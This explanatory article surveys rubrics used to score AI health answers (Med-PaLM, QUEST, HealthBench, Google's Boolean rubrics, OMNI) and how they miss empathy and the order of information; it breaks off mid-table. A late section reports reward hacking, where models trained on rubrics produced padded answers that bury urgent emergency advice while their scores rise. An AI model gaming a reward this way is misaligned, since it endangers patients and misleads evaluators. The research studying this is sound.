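# Scoring rubrics for AI health answers, and what they miss about empathy and organisation

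## How scoring rubrics for medical chatbot answers work

A scoring rubric is a written set of criteria, with a scale or point values, for judging an answer. Teachers mark essays with rubrics, and medical schools use them to grade students' encounters with patients. Since 2022 researchers have also used them to judge answers to health questions from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A clinician, a patient or another model scores the answer on each criterion. Most rubrics group the criteria into domains, broad qualities such as accuracy or safety that each get a separate score.

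Rubrics vary more in how they treat clinical empathy and organisation. Clinical empathy means understanding a patient's situation and feelings, communicating that understanding and acting on it. Organisation means the order, grouping, length and emphasis of an answer's content. A reply to a frightened parent can be correct in every sentence and still open with the rarest and worst diagnosis, or leave the advice to go to hospital until the ninth paragraph. Whether the score reflects these problems depends on the rubric's design.

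### Why open answers need a rubric

A computer can mark a multiple-choice exam by matching each reply to an answer key. In one item from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, a 65-year-old man with high blood pressure has a particular heart murmur, and the candidate picks the most likely cause from five options. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, the 2023 paper in which Google researchers presented a medical model called Med-PaLM, includes both exam items like this and questions that people type into search engines, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?" The search questions have no answer key, and a suitable answer might be three sentences long for one reader and a page long for another.

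One shortcut is to have software measure how closely a chatbot's answer resembles a model answer written by an expert, but sound answers can score poorly this way. *A Proposed S.C.O.R.E. Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models* (Tan, Elangovan and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on patients' questions about eye disease and medicines. On BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, the eye disease answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.02. Scored by hand, the same answers averaged 5 out of 5 for safety and 4.2 for agreement with clinical consensus. Two of the paper's authors did the hand scoring, so the high marks are weak evidence that the model was good. The low overlap scores are easier to interpret, because two sound answers to a medical question can share very few phrases, and often no single model answer exists.

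### The choices in building one

Rubric designers first decide which domains to score. Tan and colleagues chose safety, consensus, objectivity, reproducibility and explainability, none of which covers empathy or clarity.

Rubric designers also need to choose a scale. The most common is the Likert scale, an ordered set of choices. Tan and colleagues gave raters a statement for each domain, with replies from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and left them to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual evaluation of medical models, defines every point. On its consensus item, a 4 means mostly aligned with only minor imprecision, and a 3 means that the answer is not clearly wrong but its support is unclear. A yes-or-no criterion is quicker to apply, but raters have to mark a half-met requirement as either met or unmet. Other rubrics, such as OpenAI's HealthBench,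 give each criterion a number of points and can subtract points for a dangerous statement. Raters can also compare two answers side by side and pick the better one on each quality, which shows small differences but not whether either answer was good enough.

Criteria may be general or case-specific. A general criterion, such as "the answer omits nothing important", applies to every question and leaves the rater to decide what was important. A case-specific rubric for a question about chest pain would require the answer to tell the reader to call an ambulance. This shifts some of the judgement from the rater to the person writing the criteria, who must write new ones for each question.

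The choice of raters matters as much as the rubric's wording. Clinicians can spot a wrong dose but may be less suited to judging whether a layperson would understand the answer or feel reassured by it. Laypeople have the opposite strengths. Researchers increasingly use a model grader, an LLM that applies the rubric to another model's answers. Raters should not know who wrote each answer, because a rater who expects chatbots to be cold may rate their answers that way.

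The last step is combining the scores, which can hide serious faults. Three raters who give an answer 5, 5 and 2 produce the same mean as three who all give it 4, even though one of the first group saw something badly wrong. Adding up scores from different domains can also let a warm tone offset a missing warning. Many researchers therefore report each domain separately, which leaves them without a single figure for ranking models.

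### The usual domains

The most complete account of what researchers score is *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, by Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024). They reviewed 142 studies in which people judged health-related LLM output, found 17 recurring dimensions and grouped them under five principles, whose initials form the framework's name, QUEST.

| Principle | Dimensions | What a rater might have to decide |
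|---|---|---|
| Quality of information | Accuracy, relevance, currency, comprehensiveness, consistency, agreement, usefulness | Were all the suggested diagnoses plausible? |
| Understanding and reasoning | Understanding, reasoning | Are there signs of correct reasoning steps? |
| Expression style and persona | Clarity, empathy | Does the answer show humanlike empathy, or is it neutral? |
| Safety and harm | Bias, harm, self-awareness, fabrication or plagiarism | Could any of the information do harm? |
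| Trust and confidence | Trust, satisfaction | How satisfied was the user, from 1 to 10? |

Seven of the 17 dimensions concern the information itself. Empathy and clarity share a principle of their own, whose title treats them as matters of style. Tam and colleagues define empathy as recognising and reflecting the emotions or tone in the user's message. That covers the first parts of clinical empathy but not acting on what one has understood, for instance by putting the answer to the patient's real worry first. (Researchers disagree about how to define and measure empathy, and their instruments differ accordingly.)

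Tam and colleagues have no separate dimension for organisation. The closest is clarity, under which they also include conciseness, readability and fluency. Some of the reviewed studies used an older tool, the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool, which does rate organisation, along with word choice and layout. Health educators developed it for printed leaflets.

Teams using QUEST should choose the dimensions that suit their task. Tam and colleagues suggest that an evaluation of a patient-facing tool might stress understanding, clarity and empathy. They recommend at least 130 sample answers for clinical decision support and a panel of six raters for clinical uses. The studies they reviewed fell well short. Those on decision support, arguably the riskiest use, had a median of two raters and 22 samples. Only 41 of the 142 studies stated that raters did not know the source of the answers,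 and 80 did not report whether raters knew.

### Med-PaLM and the missing axis

Google's Med-PaLM papers supplied an early and influential rubric. For the 2023 paper, the researchers held focus groups and interviews with clinicians in the UK, the US and India to find out what an answer should be judged on. Three clinicians then tried the draft on 25 question-and-answer pairs from each dataset, and the team revised the instructions until the three were rating in a similar way. The resulting axes, as the paper calls its domains, covered:

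- agreement with scientific consensus
- correct and incorrect comprehension, recall and reasoning
- inappropriate or incorrect content
- missing content
- the extent and likelihood of harm
- bias, meaning information that does not hold for some group of patients

Nine clinicians used these to rate answers to 140 questions, with one clinician rating each answer. Five laypeople in India rated only whether an answer addressed what the person wanted to know and whether it helped.

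Scoring omissions and errors on separate axes revealed a gain and a loss that a single quality score would have combined. Med-PaLM left out important information in 15.3% of its answers, compared with 47.6% for Flan-PaLM, the general model from which the team derived it. But 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers contained inappropriate or incorrect content, slightly more than Flan-PaLM's 16.1% and far more than the 1.4% for clinicians' answers. The researchers think the likely reason is that Med-PaLM had learned to write longer answers, which omit less but leave more room for error.

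Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, evaluated Med-PaLM 2, which followed Med-PaLM within months. They first rated it on the axes used for Med-PaLM and found its answers hard to tell from physicians' answers, partly because 140 questions were too few to detect modest differences. They then showed physicians pairs of answers to 1,066 questions and asked which was better on nine axes: consensus, comprehension, recall, reasoning, unwanted content, omissions, demographic bias, and the extent and likelihood of harm. The raters preferred the model's answers to physicians' answers on every axis except unwanted content.

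Singhal and colleagues did not ask raters which answer was kinder or easier to follow. In their limitations, they named empathy as a further dimension that was likely to matter, and they wrote that their rubric was "not a formally validated qualitative instrument". Validating it would mean testing whether the items cover what they should, whether the same rater gives the same score twice, and whether scores track anything outside the rubric. They also noted that the model's answers were longer, which may have helped those answers' ratings. In the 140-question set, the model's median answer length was 794 characters, against 337.5 for physicians. Length is part of organisation, so a quality outside the rubric may have influenced the scores.

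### What the field measures

Two large reviews suggest that Med-PaLM's priorities were typical. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classified 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024. Of these, 95.4% evaluated accuracy, 15.8% evaluated fairness, bias and toxicity (counted together), 4.6% evaluated practical questions of deployment, and 1.2% evaluated calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). Only 5% used data from real patient care. The most common task was testing medical knowledge (44.5%), often with exam questions.

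Those percentages leave out empathy because Bedi and colleagues had no category for it. They adapted their seven dimensions from general frameworks for testing language models and worked largely from titles and abstracts. The review is therefore good evidence that accuracy dominates, but it cannot show how rarely researchers scored empathy.

The more recent review, *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026), covers only human raters. It examined 71 studies published up to July 2025 in which people judged whether LLM answers were trustworthy. Adding up the figures in its tables shows that 47 of the 71 panels had five members or fewer, including 22 with only one or two. Five-point scales were the most common, used in 24 studies. Another 23 used a rubric devised for that one study, while only two used a validated instrument by itself.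 The limitation the studies reported most often was the subjectivity of the raters, and some reported trouble telling neighbouring points on the scale apart.

Yang and colleagues grouped the studies' many labels into six indicators: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. Under clarity, they counted understandability in 27 of the 71 studies and structural coherence, meaning a logical and well-structured answer, in five. So about one study in 14 explicitly scored something close to organisation. Empathy is not among the six, but the review placed labels that fitted no common indicator under "other", and its subject was reliability, to which empathy is arguably marginal. Yang and colleagues also criticise cases in which clinicians rated empathy or comprehensibility on patients' behalf, so some of the studies did measure empathy.

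*Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a 2026 review of research on health communication, found that expert judgement remains the main method of evaluation and that few measures come from validated tools. *Methods of Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Health Care Applications Used by Nonprofessionals* (Keuchel, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) describes the available guidance on evaluating chatbots that laypeople use as limited and fragmented.

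### When raters agree, and by how much

With panels this small, the results depend heavily on whether two raters would score the same answer alike. Researchers usually report a statistic for this agreement, but the same ratings can appear to agree well under one statistic and poorly under another.

Suppose two clinicians label the same 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. Both label 90 of them safe. Only the first clinician labels five of the remaining ten unsafe, and only the second labels the other five unsafe. They agree on 90 of the 100 answers, so raw agreement is 90%.

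Raw agreement flatters raters who would often have matched by luck. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar correction, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that remained to be achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. Both clinicians say "safe" 95% of the time. If they assigned labels at random at that rate, they would both say "safe" for 0.95 × 0.95 of the answers and both say "unsafe" for 0.05 × 0.05, which makes 90.5% agreement. The observed agreement is slightly lower, at 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which is usually interpreted as no agreement beyond chance. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*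 notes that it can affect every kappa-type measure when observed and chance agreement are both high.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different estimate of chance agreement. For two categories, his coefficient, AC1, multiplies the share of ratings in each category by the share outside it and adds the results, which here gives 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. The rest of the formula is the same, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89. Gwet's chance term is largest, at 0.5, when raters use both labels equally, and it shrinks as one label becomes more common, while kappa's grows towards 1. If the clinicians had instead agreed on 45 safe and 45 unsafe answers and split on ten as before, both coefficients would be 0.80.

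The gap also appears in real data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, four pairs of raters agreed 88% to 100% of the time on schizoid personality disorder. Kappa ranged from 0.57 to 1.00, and AC1 from 0.76 to 1.00.

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reports an objection by the statisticians Werner Vach and Oke Gerke to treating AC1 as a corrected kappa. They argue that the two coefficients rest on different models of chance, so replacing one with the other changes what is measured. The invented clinicians flagged ten answers as unsafe between them and agreed on none of them. The kappa of −0.05 is more informative for anyone who wants the panel to catch unsafe answers, while the AC1 of 0.89 is more informative for someone who wants to know how often a second clinician would have given the same label. The raw counts are useful for both purposes,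 but few papers print them. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns that the usual verbal grades for kappa, such as "moderate" or "substantial", do not apply to AC1.

For Likert scales, Gwet devised AC2, a weighted version of his agreement measure AC1. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends AC2 for ordered categories. The weights make a disagreement between 1 and 5 count more than one between 4 and 5.

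In QUEST, Tam and colleagues advise teams to retrain raters and repeat the exercise until they reach consensus, for example a kappa of 0.7. But kappa falls when most ratings are the same, as they are when a good chatbot gives mostly safe answers, so careful raters could miss that threshold for a long time.

Even high agreement between raters gives no information about qualities they weren't asked to score. For the Med-PaLM 2 ratings, kappa was above 0.8 on ten of the 12 questions put to physicians. It was lower, though still above 0.6, on whether an answer missed important content and whether it included unnecessary content, the two items closest to organisation.

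### Four ways a rubric can miss a quality

The simplest way a rubric can fail is by leaving out a criterion. The Med-PaLM axes have no item for empathy, so a curt answer and a kind one with the same content should get the same marks. Anyone can spot this gap by reading the rubric, and adding an item fixes it.

A criterion that merges several qualities is harder to notice than a missing one, because the rubric appears to cover them all. One of the nine Med-PaLM 2 axes asked which answer had more content that it should not have, "either because it is inaccurate or irrelevant". This was the one axis on which physicians beat the model, but the result does not show whether the model made more mistakes or included more irrelevant material, and those faults need very different remedies. "Clarity" has the same weakness when it covers vocabulary, length and structure, since an answer that uses plain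 words but is badly organised may get an average score. Studies used the label "usefulness" so differently that Yang and colleagues had to classify it as relevance in some and as completeness or clarity in others.

Even when a rubric scores a quality, the score may not show why the rater gave it. Tan and colleagues gave one answer about diabetic eye disease 3 out of 5 for consensus because it listed impaired colour vision and visual field defects as common symptoms, which they are not. Without the paper's explanation, readers could have thought the answer followed an outdated guideline or made a dangerous omission. This problem is likely to be worse for empathy. A 2 might mean that the answer ignored the patient's fear, or that it expressed sympathy in a way the rater found false. A developer who responded by adding more sympathetic phrases would fix the first problem but make the second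 worse. Raters can explain their scores in free-text comments, which the OMNI pilot collected from the same clinicians who gave the ratings.

Finally, researchers may alter the answers before anyone rates them, sometimes for good reasons. Headings and bullet points may reveal which answer came from a chatbot, and Singhal and colleagues suspected that their model had earned some of its marks through length alone. Removing the formatting or trimming every answer to the same length makes the comparison of content fairer. It also removes much of the organisation that a patient would have seen, so even a well-worded item on structure then measures the researchers' editing. Instructions to the model can have a similar effect. Tan and colleagues asked for concise replies and capped them at 256 tokens, somewhat under 200 words, which left little room for an answer to be badly organised. These changes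 don't show up in the rubric or the scores, so readers have to look for them in the description of how the researchers prepared the answers.

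## Checklists of yes-or-no criteria: HealthBench and Google's Boolean rubrics

A checklist rubric judges an answer against narrow criteria, each of which the answer either meets or doesn't. For example, a rater decides whether the answer mentions a particular warning sign and whether it gives the right dose, instead of rating its completeness from 1 to 5. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, is the best-known rubric of this kind for health. The same year, Google researchers published a method for turning Likert questions into yes-or-no ones.

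Checklists leave raters less to decide, which tends to make their ratings more consistent. But an answer's score depends only on which criteria it meets, so its order and tone don't count unless a criterion covers them.

### What HealthBench contains

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations of one or more messages, each ending with a user's message that the model under test must answer. The users include laypeople and health professionals, according to *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025), by Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues at Synduct. The company used the benchmark to test DR. INFO, its own assistant for clinicians.

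Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026), a later project that builds on these rubrics, reports that 262 physicians contributed over 11 months. *HealthBench*, in the National Law Review, reports 48,562 unique criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults such as false or harmful advice.

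OpenAI also publishes two subsets of HealthBench. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses 34 criteria that recur across conversations and that at least two physicians validated. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that models handled badly.

Every conversation belongs to one of seven themes:

- emergency referrals (spotting urgent cases without sending everyone to hospital)
- context seeking (noticing that a detail is missing and asking for it)
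- global health (fitting advice to local diseases and resources)
- health data tasks (summarising notes, interpreting test results, drafting documents)
- expertise-tailored communication (suiting the language to a layperson or a professional)
- responding under uncertainty
- response depth (neither too brief nor too long)

HealthBench groups its conversations by theme and its criteria by five "axes". The table describes the axes and shows how many items each had when Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on health data tasks.

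| Axis | What its criteria check | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Did the answer do what the user asked, in the requested format? | 177 | 28% |
| Context awareness | Did it take account of the user's role, region and earlier messages? | 145 | 23% |
| Completeness | Did it include all the essential information? | 142 | 22% |
| Accuracy | Was it factually correct, with suitable signs of uncertainty? | 129 | 20% |
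| Communication quality | Was it clear, well structured and suitably technical? | 47 | 7% |

These shares describe only one theme, and writing up notes on request probably gives instruction following more weight than a worried parent's question would. Still, communication quality has barely a third as many items as the next smallest axis. Because a HealthBench score is a sum of points, a model that communicated badly but did well on everything else would lose few points on a test set like this.

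Organisation falls under the communication axis, which covers structure. Empathy has no axis of its own, and Ravichandran and colleagues do not mention it when describing the five axes. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists accuracy, safety, communication, context awareness, completeness and appropriate escalation as the qualities the company uses its health benchmarks to assess. Any credit for warmth would have to come under communication.

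### How points become a score

A model grader, GPT-4.1, reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. OpenAI found that this grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The score for one answer is then:

score = (sum of points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points available)

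Negative criteria count only in the numerator, so meeting one lowers the score. HealthBench averages the scores over all conversations and clips the average to between 0 and 1.

Ravichandran and colleagues work through a case from the Hard subset. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a large joint bleed, that blood pressure is still dropping after a dose of clotting factor, and that they are "not really sure what to do". The criteria shown are:

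- tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences (+10)
- fails to direct the user to call for emergency help (−10)
- mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure (+7)
- recommends clotting factor with a specific dose (+8)

DR. INFO recommended fluids, which earned 7 points. It never told the clinician to call for help, so it missed the 10 points available for that and had another 10 deducted. It discussed clotting factor without giving a dose, which earned nothing. The total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12.

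In Ravichandran and colleagues' version of the formula, such an answer scores 0, because their code clips each answer's score before averaging. Yang and colleagues report a score of −0.25 for an answer in which a model invented examination findings for a child with an ear infection. The difference matters for safety because, when each score is clipped, a dangerous answer lowers a model's average no more than a useless one does.

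### Scores and a successor

HealthBench scores rose quickly at first, with OpenAI reporting 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for o3, a reasoning model from 2025. On the Hard subset, GPT-4o scored 0.0%, which may be a negative average clipped to zero, and o3 scored 31.6%. Ravichandran and colleagues later reported 46% for GPT-5 on the same subset and 68% for DR. INFO, which looks up medical literature before answering.

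OpenAI also had physicians write answers. Physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them. By April 2025, The Decoder reported, unedited answers from o3 and GPT-4.1 matched or beat those of physicians on all five axes, including communication quality, as far as the physicians' criteria captured it.

In 2026 OpenAI introduced HealthBench Professional, which uses real chats between clinicians and models. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Vellum, an AI software company, listed its score as 63.4%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60.9% and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5%. Astra's figure needs some caution because OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench values on 22 September after misconfiguring the earlier runs, according to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

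These scores are adjusted for length, to offset the points a model can gain by writing more. LLMReference's leaderboard page, *HealthBench*, shows that on the original benchmark, this adjustment raised the score of a model in the GPT-5.6 family from 55.6 to 57.0. The model's answers averaged 1,764 characters. The adjustment addresses one part of organisation by reducing the advantage of rambling answers, but it doesn't address order, because moving a sentence leaves the length unchanged.

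### Google's Boolean rubrics

*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes how Google's researchers started with Likert questions and split the complicated ones into many yes-or-no questions. They call the result a Precise Boolean rubric, after the term for values that are either true or false. They tested it on questions about metabolic health, which covers diabetes, heart disease and obesity.

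Suppose raters score how well an answer uses a person's health data on a Likert scale from 1 to 5. One rater might give a 3 because the answer ignored a blood sugar result, and another might give a 4 because it used the sleep data well. The Boolean version could have separate questions on whether the answer mentions the blood sugar result, correctly describes it as high, refers to the sleep data, and gives advice that follows from either. The two raters would then probably agree on each item, and a developer could see which items the answer failed.

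However, the full list of questions took human raters too long, and many questions are irrelevant to any given answer, such as one about cholesterol when the user asked about sleep. The team therefore used Google's Gemini model to filter the list. Given the user's question, the answer and one criterion, Gemini classifies the criterion as relevant or irrelevant. Raters see only the criteria that pass this filter, and the shortened list is called an Adaptive Precise Boolean rubric.

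To check the filter, three medical experts labeled criteria as relevant or irrelevant, and the team treated the majority view as correct. Gemini matched it 77% of the time. Raters agreed with each other about as well when using Gemini's selection as when using the experts'. This suggests that the filter keeps ratings consistent, but raters can't disagree about relevant criteria it wrongly drops, because they never see them, and those criteria don't affect the score.

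Metwally and McDuff report three advantages over Likert scales:

- **Agreement.** Raters agreed more closely, as measured by the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects differences between answers and how much reflects differences between raters.
- **Time.** The adaptive rubric took about half as long to complete as the Likert questions, for experts and non-experts alike.
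- **Sensitivity.** When the team gave the model more of a person's health data to work with, Boolean scores rose steadily. Likert scores changed little, especially when a model did the rating.

The team also tested whether the rubrics could detect answers it had deliberately made worse. It took real data from 141 people with conditions such as diabetes and high cholesterol, and had a model answer health questions about each person twice, once with the person's full data and once with a prompt that left out the key test results and told the model not to use personal data. An automatic rater scored both answers. Boolean scores dropped clearly for the worse answers, while the drops in Likert scores were smaller and less consistent.

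That is good evidence that yes-or-no items catch missing content, but weak evidence about empathy or organisation, because the researchers degraded the answers by removing information. A test of organisation would keep every fact and shuffle the paragraphs, and a test of empathy would remove the kind phrases. Metwally and McDuff accept that the finer gradations of a Likert scale can be useful in some situations, and judging tone may be one of them.

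### Two different answers with the same score

Suppose a woman writes that she has had pressure in her chest for an hour, that her left arm feels heavy and that she is terrified. A physician writes this rubric for her message:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells her to go to hospital now, by ambulance | +10 |
| Explains that this could be a heart attack | +7 |
| Tells her not to drive herself | +5 |
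| Advises against waiting to see whether the pressure passes | +5 |
| Asks whether she is sweating or short of breath | +3 |

One answer opens with "go to hospital now" and explains why in four short sentences. Another begins with muscle strain, heartburn and panic attacks, and gives the same instruction in its ninth bullet point. The woman might stop reading at "panic attacks" and miss the instruction. Both answers still score 30/30, or 1.0, because they meet all five criteria.

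Answers that differ in tone can also get the same score. A cold answer might begin, "Symptoms consistent with myocardial infarction. Attend hospital." A warm one might begin, "I can see why you're frightened, and you were right to ask. This could be a heart attack, so please call an ambulance now." If both go on to meet the remaining criteria, they both score 1.0, although only the second responds to her fear.

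Neither result depends on the points chosen. The formula uses only the list of criteria an answer meets, so two answers that meet the same criteria get the same score, however else they differ. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) point out in *ExecRubrics* that a weighted sum also assumes each criterion contributes independently, so it cannot express a rule such as "if the advice to go to hospital is missing, nothing else counts".

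Dhole and colleagues propose writing rubrics as short computer programs, which can contain rules of that kind. The gain was negligible on HealthBench conversations, where the task was to pick the better of two answers and guessing would be right half the time. The best program was right 53% of the time, compared with 52% for a model grader applying ordinary written criteria. GPT-5.5 was right 64% of the time without a rubric. This test used a few general criteria instead of the physicians' case-specific ones, so the result is weak evidence about HealthBench's own rubrics, but it suggests that more flexible scoring rules are of limited use when the criteria are vague.

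### Physicians can write criteria for order and tone

The rubric for the woman with chest pain could be called incomplete, since adding criteria separates the answers. If 10 points are added for giving the instruction in the first two sentences, the direct answer scores 40/40 and the one with the buried instruction scores 30/40, or 0.75. If 5 points are added to the original rubric instead for acknowledging her fear, the warm answer stays at 1.0 and the cold one drops to 30/35, or 0.86.

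HealthBench's physicians did write criteria like this. The haemophilia rubric, for example, scores late advice differently from missing advice. An answer that mentions fluids and gives a correct dose of clotting factor scores 25/25 if the call for help comes in the first two sentences. If the call comes at the end, the answer misses the 10 points for promptness but avoids the penalty, and scores 15/25, or 0.60. If it never comes, the penalty applies and the score is 5/25, or 0.20. That ranking seems about right. Another example from Ravichandran and colleagues, about a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis whose oxygen level is falling, gives five of its ten points for an early, clear emergency referral.

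Some criteria also address tone. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) quotes one for a user who writes only, "My baby has a fever." Under this criterion, the answer should recommend care with enough urgency but "avoid being overly alarmist", and the emergency referral "should not be overly verbose, unclear, or indirect".

So checklists can capture order and at least some aspects of tone, but only if someone thinks of the problem in advance for each conversation. A physician can list the facts that a good answer needs, but an answer can go wrong in far more ways, including a misplaced paragraph, a flat opening or a reassurance that sounds false. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this imbalance by using a language model to sort criteria into those that reward an answer for containing something and those that check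 for errors or for things it should avoid. In HealthBench, the first group carried 76.1% of the weight and the second 22.5%.

The fever criterion also combines several requirements, as the Med-PaLM 2 question about unwanted content did, so a calm but long-winded answer gets the same failing mark as a brief but frightening one.

### When the rubric becomes a training reward

A missing criterion matters more when developers use the rubric to train a model, because then the score affects how the model writes.

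In reinforcement learning with rubrics, a model writes several answers to the same question, often eight. A model grader scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely in future. The method used in the studies below, called GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (answer's score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

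Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. The two answers to the woman with chest pain have the same score and therefore the same advantage, so training doesn't favour the one that opens with the hospital. Training can still change a quality that earns no points, but only indirectly, if that quality tends to occur alongside something that does earn points.

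Health-SCORE tests this kind of training with a reusable rubric. Yang and colleagues at the health technology company Optum took the HealthBench criteria for health data tasks and grouped those that expressed the same principle, which produced 29 general criteria. For example, a criterion against inventing a laboratory result and another against inventing a symptom might both become a general rule against making up clinical information. A model selects the relevant criteria for each conversation, about 11 or 12 on average. The reward is the average score across those criteria, with +1 for meeting a positive criterion, −1 for meeting a negative one and 0 otherwise.

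Two of the 29 criteria concern organisation. One discourages long, redundant or jargon-filled answers, and the other favours headings and bullet points in clinical notes. None concerns empathy. Another criterion requires the answer to convey high risk and the need for urgent action, but does not specify where in the answer to do so.

The team trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and scored them on the physicians' original HealthBench criteria. Training with Health-SCORE raised scores more than training with a generic rubric did. For the larger model, accuracy, completeness and instruction following all improved, while communication quality was similar whichever rubric the team used. That is roughly what would be expected from the lack of criteria, although the communication axis has so few items that a modest change could be hard to detect.

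Training with Health-SCORE shortened the model's answers from an average of 683 tokens to 364. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Training on the physicians' own criteria shortened them to 425. The criterion against long answers may explain some of this, but Yang and colleagues did not test removing it.

Other teams have found the opposite effect on length. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained a small model on medical questions using machine-generated rubrics in which about 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something. Three strong models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. They rated the trained model's answers better on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but rated the untrained model's better on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91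 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has the most direct evidence about order. Its researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on medical rubrics with about 30 criteria each. They then tested it on HealthBench's case-specific criteria and on its 34 consensus criteria, which often concern whether the main decision is right and clearly stated. The case-specific score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the consensus score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from roughly 3,000 characters to 11,700. In one emergency, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. The trained model's answer to the parent of the feverish baby was 10,890 characters long and met neither of the two consensus criteria for that conversation.

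The researchers also tested the reward itself by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and measuring how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Mentioning a checklist item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. In a further test, adding the same material raised the reward by a similar amount whether it went at the end of an answer or in the middle (41.4 and 40.3 points). Only 35 medical questions allowed a fair comparison, and the test moved extra material, not the key advice. Even so, the result is close to what we would expect from the chest pain example.

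Answers got shorter in Health-SCORE and longer in the other two studies, most likely because of the rubrics. Health-SCORE and HealthBench both include criteria that penalise faults, while the machine-generated medical rubrics consisted almost entirely of things to include. But the teams also used different models and questions, and nobody has compared the rubrics directly. None of the three studies reported a separate score for warmth, so the effect of this training on empathy is unknown.

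*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found that length was only part of the problem. Halving the maximum length during training made answers 42% shorter but barely moved the consensus score, which reached 27.1. Changing how the points were added up helped more. The researchers sorted each rubric's criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. A model could then no longer make up for missing urgent advice with easy points from the same group. This raised the consensus score to 34.9 without changing the wording of the criteria. Rewriting each group as a short description, with a statement of what would make an answer fail, raised it to 36.8. Both scores are well below the untrained model's 54.1, partly because points from different groups were still added together and extra material still earned points.

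The researchers also tried the simplest remedy by adding one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. When points were added up as usual, the consensus score rose from 26.0 to 34.2 and the case-specific score did not worsen. But the model grader applied the new criterion poorly. A second model reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that the grader had failed on this criterion and judged 52% of those failures unwarranted.

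## Ratings and written reasons from the same clinicians: the OMNI pilot

A clinician who marks an answer down for empathy usually knows why, but the rating alone doesn't show the reason. Clinicians using the OMNI rubric rate an answer and also write down their reasons. A team led from Flinders University in Adelaide developed the rubric and tried it on 250 answers, 200 produced by AI models and 50 written by physicians on Reddit (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*). The clinicians gave 9,600 ratings and wrote 4,010 free-text comments, so readers can compare the scores with reasons from the same clinicians.

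### From six axes to ten domains

The team first searched the literature and found 69 relevant publications. HealthBench, QUEST and the review of 519 studies by Bedi and colleagues influenced the first draft most. Like HealthBench, the draft had a few broad axes: accuracy, completeness and safety, communication quality, context awareness, instruction following, and referencing. Raters would have marked a point on a continuous line from −10 ("strongly disagree") to +10 ("strongly agree").

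Six axes kept the form short, but each covered several qualities. On "completeness and safety", for example, a thorough answer that gives a dangerous dose and a harmless answer that leaves half the question unanswered could both score near zero.

A panel of 23 experts, all investigators on the study, then revised the draft over three rounds of email. The panel included physicians, pharmacists, psychologists, health administrators and AI researchers. It made Safety, Empathetic, Recognizes Uncertainty and Avoids Coerciveness separate domains, because the broad axes had obscured these qualities by grouping them with others. The panel found the separate domains clearer and easier to use. It also replaced the continuous line with four choices, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", leaving out a neutral midpoint so that raters would have to choose between agreeing and disagreeing. It added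 a "not applicable" option for cases where the quality was irrelevant.

| Domain | What raters consider | Place in the first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Facts, current clinical standards, grasp of key concepts | Its own axis |
| Safety | Risk of harm, critical actions, referral and escalation | Shared an axis with completeness |
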